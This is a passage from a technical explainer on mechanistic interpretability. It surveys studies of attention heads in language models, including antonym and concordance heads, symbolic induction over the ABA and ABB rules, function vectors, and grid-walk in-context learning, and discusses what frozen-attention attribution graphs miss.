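Here $v_f$ is the direction of the "correct answer" feature and $v_g$ is the direction of some other feature. The closest matches were features that mark relevant content in other contexts, although these were nearly perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream. A matrix can make perpendicular features match by discarding the differences between them. For example, if $W_K$ adds two coordinates together, features that point along those coordinates become identical, so the head treats them alike. When the researchers ran the same comparison on the head that attends within split years such as 1776, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

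Luger and colleagues call a single behaviour their "best guess" but say they aren't fully convinced. They had looked at only a handful of examples and lacked a description of the head precise enough to test on other examples. Their caution seems right, because almost any copied text is "relevant" in some sense, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

### Reversing a meaning and checking a relation

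Haiku completes `Le contraire de "petit" est "` with "grand", a word that isn't in the prompt. The original graph for this example has edges from features for "small" to features for "large", so it shows the change of meaning but not what triggers it.

Kamath and colleagues found that a limited group of heads carries these edges. The important features in these heads' attention scores include "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. Suppressing the "opposite" features in the queries sharply reduced support for "grand", and the model began to predict "petit" and words of similar meaning, such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

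The wrong answers are still French words related to smallness, so the model kept the topic and the language and failed only to reverse the meaning. We would therefore expect a frozen model to keep turning "small" into "large" if "synonyme" replaced "contraire".

In another example, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". The answer depends on whether the stated colour matches the banana's. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this.

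Concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and discordance heads do so when they clash. Concordance heads write a "plausible properties of things" feature, and discordance heads write a "discordant statements" feature. The same word supports "Yes" in one prompt and "No" in the other because different heads attend to it. The edges alone don't make this clear, since both sets of heads draw on a similar mixture of noun features at "banana".

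An intervention on the queries supports this. When the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, the concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". This behavior depends on a match, as induction does, but it is not induction in the usual sense because no pattern repeats.

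### Rules over arbitrary words

Suppose a prompt lists "dog lamp dog", then "ink rose ink", then "moon chair", and the model has to finish the last group. The pattern makes the answer "moon". A literal induction head can't predict this, because "chair" has not occurred earlier in the prompt.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B such problems with randomly chosen tokens. Each followed either this rule, which they write as ABA, or the rule ABB. The model got 95% of them right. They propose that three groups of heads do the work:

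1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, attend from the third word of each example to its earlier copy. They carry the copy's position within the example instead of its identity. The third "dog" position thus gets the label "same as the first word", which serves as the variable A.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in intermediate layers, attend from the end of the prompt to the last word of each completed example. They carry the variable found there, and so predict that A comes next.
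3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, attend to the word that fills role A in the unfinished example and copy it. Here that word is "moon".

To find the heads that carry variables, Yang and colleagues compared pairs of prompts like this one:

- "dog lamp dog, ink rose ink, moon chair" (ABA)
- "lamp dog dog, rose ink ink, chair moon" (ABB)

Each example ends in the same word in both prompts, but that word plays role A in the first prompt and role B in the second. The correct answer to both is "moon". The researchers ran the model on the first prompt and replaced one head's output with its output from the second. If the head carries the variable, the model should now apply ABB to "moon chair" and answer "chair". This is a clever design, because "chair" is wrong for both original prompts, so the head can't simply have brought the other prompt's answer with it. They scored each head by

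$$s = \big(f^*[\text{chair}] - f^*[\text{moon}]\big) - \big(f[\text{chair}] - f[\text{moon}]\big)$$

where $f$ gives the logits in the normal run and $f^*$ those after the replacement. For retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same and exchanged the two words of the unfinished example.

Removing the highest-scoring heads of any one group soon reduced the probability of the correct answer to almost nothing. Removing the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers had this effect only once nearly all the heads were gone. The attention patterns were consistent with the proposal. However, the scores come from only 20 prompts, and the outputs of the first two groups still contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the variables as approximate.

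A head's score for symbolic induction barely correlated with its prefix-matching score on random tokens (r = 0.13). A search for literal induction heads would therefore miss most symbolic induction heads, just as it can miss fuzzy induction heads.

Models don't always solve the task this way. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained models with GPT-2 Small's architecture from scratch on the same two rules, with one completed example per prompt. They found three symbol abstraction heads but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Their models seem to store the two words of the unfinished example in separate subspaces at the last position, then apply a rotation that depends on the rule and moves the right word to where the output layer can read it. The evidence for the rotation comes from projections and decoders, so it is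 less direct than the evidence for the heads.

Li and Webb also tested whether the models represent roles at all. They shifted the vector $z$ at the example's third word from one role to the other:

$$z \leftarrow z - \hat e_A + \hat e_B$$

Here $\hat e_A$ and $\hat e_B$ are the average vectors at that position under the two rules. They then counted how often the model switched to the answer that the other rule would give. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, it switched only 5% of the time, although it handled new prompts well. With ten rules, it switched 95% of the time. Correct answers therefore don't guarantee that a model works with roles. With further training, even the models with small vocabularies came to rely on roles.

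An MLP network with no attention switched every time in all five runs, so freezing attention would remove nothing from an explanation of it. The loss comes from how a model implements the rule, and the rule itself doesn't require attention.

### Function vectors and few-shot learning

In few-shot learning, a prompt contains several solved examples of a task, followed by a new case. Olsson and colleagues saw repeating an arbitrary sequence as a simple form of this, and hoped to connect induction heads to few-shot learning in general. A competing account attributes few-shot learning to function-vector heads, which seemed to carry the output language in Feucht and colleagues' translation experiments.

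Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, identified such heads as follows. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the model could no longer infer the task, and restored one head's average output at a time. The heads that did most to recover the correct answer form a set $\mathcal{A}$, which contains 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Adding up their average outputs gives the function vector for task $t$:

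$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_h$$

The researchers added this vector to the residual stream when the prompt contained no examples. On six tasks, GPT-J's average accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples. The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. With the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", adding the antonym vector raised the share of continuations that contained the opposite of x from 0.3% to 67.7%.

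Function-vector heads mostly attend to the answers in the examples. This resembles induction because each answer follows a question of the same form as the new one, but not all of these heads behave like induction heads on text with repeated tokens.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two accounts in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked every head by its induction score on repeated random tokens and by its function-vector score. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both scores. Even so, the two scores are related. In most models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high for function-vector score.

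This relation can make the results of an ablation experiment misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. But when they repeated the test while keeping the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads lowered accuracy no more than removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially when they kept the top induction heads.

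An earlier result seems to conflict with this. Crosbie and Shutova (2025), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed a few induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern recognition fell by up to about 32%, to near random. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that such results come from heads that do both jobs. That is plausible, but their few-shot tests used natural-language tasks, and induction heads may matter more for continuing abstract patterns.

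The answer also depends on how one measures in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the fall in loss over the course of a text. Using that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as model size increased. The older finding therefore holds for that measure but doesn't carry over to few-shot accuracy.

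In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector heads turn into induction heads. They speculate that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

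Part of the disagreement is about what "induction" means. Yin and Steinhardt's score detects only literal matches. Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between a head's symbolic induction score and its function-vector score, and conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. If so, function-vector heads perform induction over variables instead of tokens. But the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because they calculated both scores on the ABA and ABB tasks, and two measures of a head's importance for the same task are likely to agree. A stronger test would use function-vector scores from unrelated tasks, such as translation.

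### A literal circuit behind a seemingly abstract task

Behaviour that looks abstract can also have a literal explanation. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which 16 unrelated words occupy the squares of a four-by-four grid. The model sees only a long random walk, such as "apple bird milk sand...", where each word is next to the previous one on the grid, and must predict a valid next step.

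With enough context, Llama-3.1-8B gives about 90% of its probability to valid neighbours. Its average internal vectors for the 16 words also come to resemble the grid when projected onto two dimensions. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations to reflect the grid, and that this lets it do the task.

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, offers a simpler account. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, the two words are neighbours, so a circuit that repeats "bird" after "apple" always makes a valid move. To test this, Arditi removed heads from Llama-3.1-8B and measured the probability given to valid neighbours:

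| Heads removed | Probability on valid neighbours |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |

The grid-like picture survived the removal of the induction heads but not that of the previous-token heads. Arditi explains this by mixing, because the word that a previous-token head records is always a neighbour in this task. On average, the vector for word $i$ becomes

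$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. When Arditi applied this formula once to 16 random vectors, a projection of the results showed the grid. No map is necessary to produce the picture.

The account is incomplete. Previous-token heads are active from the start of the text, but the grid becomes clear only late. Without the top 32 induction heads, the model still performed well above chance and continued to improve with more context.

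*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, a reply by jackransome, tested whether the geometry itself matters. Removing a three-dimensional subspace that contained the grid lowered the probability on valid neighbours from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 89.7%. Without the top 32 "copy heads", which appear from the figures to be Arditi's previous-token heads, the model scored 28%. Removing the grid subspace as well lowered the score to 20%, barely above the 18.8% expected by chance.

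So the geometry is probably more than a byproduct, but this doesn't show that the model uses a map. The subspace contains much of what distinguishes the 16 words and their predecessors, and an induction circuit needs that information to find a match. The random subspace is also a poor control, because three random directions out of 4,096 contain very little of the variation. A better control would remove an unrelated subspace with as much variation as the grid's. For now, literal induction explains most of the performance, and the evidence for a separate, more abstract mechanism is weak.

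### What freezing hides in each case

The table compares the examples. Entries marked "Inferred" follow from how frozen graphs work or from a proposed mechanism, but no published graph confirms them.

| Case | What is matched | What is carried | What is transformed | What a frozen graph can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | A request for an answer with a "correct answer" mark | The letter "B" | Nothing | The copied "B" |
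| French antonym | "Opposite" in the query; "adjective" in the key | The meaning of "petit" | "Small" becomes "large" | The change of meaning, without its trigger |
| Colour of a banana | "Yellow" with "banana" | Features of "banana" | They become a judgement that the statement is plausible | The link from "banana" to the judgement, without the comparison (inferred) |
| ABA rule in Llama3-70B | The predicted role with the word that fills it | The word "moon" | Words become roles before the copy | The copied "moon", without the rule (inferred) |
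| Few-shot tasks | Unclear; the heads attend to the examples' answers | A description of the task | Later layers turn the new word into its answer (inferred) | Effects of the task through MLPs, but not through attention (inferred) |
| Grid tracing | The current word with a record of the preceding word (inferred) | A word that followed it earlier | Nothing | The copied word, without the match (inferred) |

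Freezing attention would obscure the ABA rule most, because the model uses the rule only to set its attention. Suppose that a retrieval head gives a score of 6 to the word in the predicted role and 0 to the other word of the unfinished example. If we ignore all other positions, "moon" gets a weight of $e^6/(e^6+1) \approx 0.998$. With a copy gain of 10, the head adds 9.98 to the logit of "moon" and 0.02 to that of "chair". Changing both completed examples to ABB swaps these two numbers in the original model but not in the frozen one, because the rule reaches the retrieval head only through its query. Pruning would probably remove the completed examples from the graph, and "moon" would look like a simple copy.

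Frozen-attention explanations could work better for function vectors, depending on how later layers use the vectors. Todd and colleagues found that the vectors have much less effect when added in late layers, so they appear to trigger further computation instead of promoting the answer directly. If MLPs do that computation, a frozen graph can include it. But the antonym example suggests that attention does some of it, since in Haiku the "opposite" features act on the queries of the heads that reverse the meaning. Researchers could measure how much attention contributes by comparing the antonym vector's effect when attention patterns are frozen with its effect when they are free to change.
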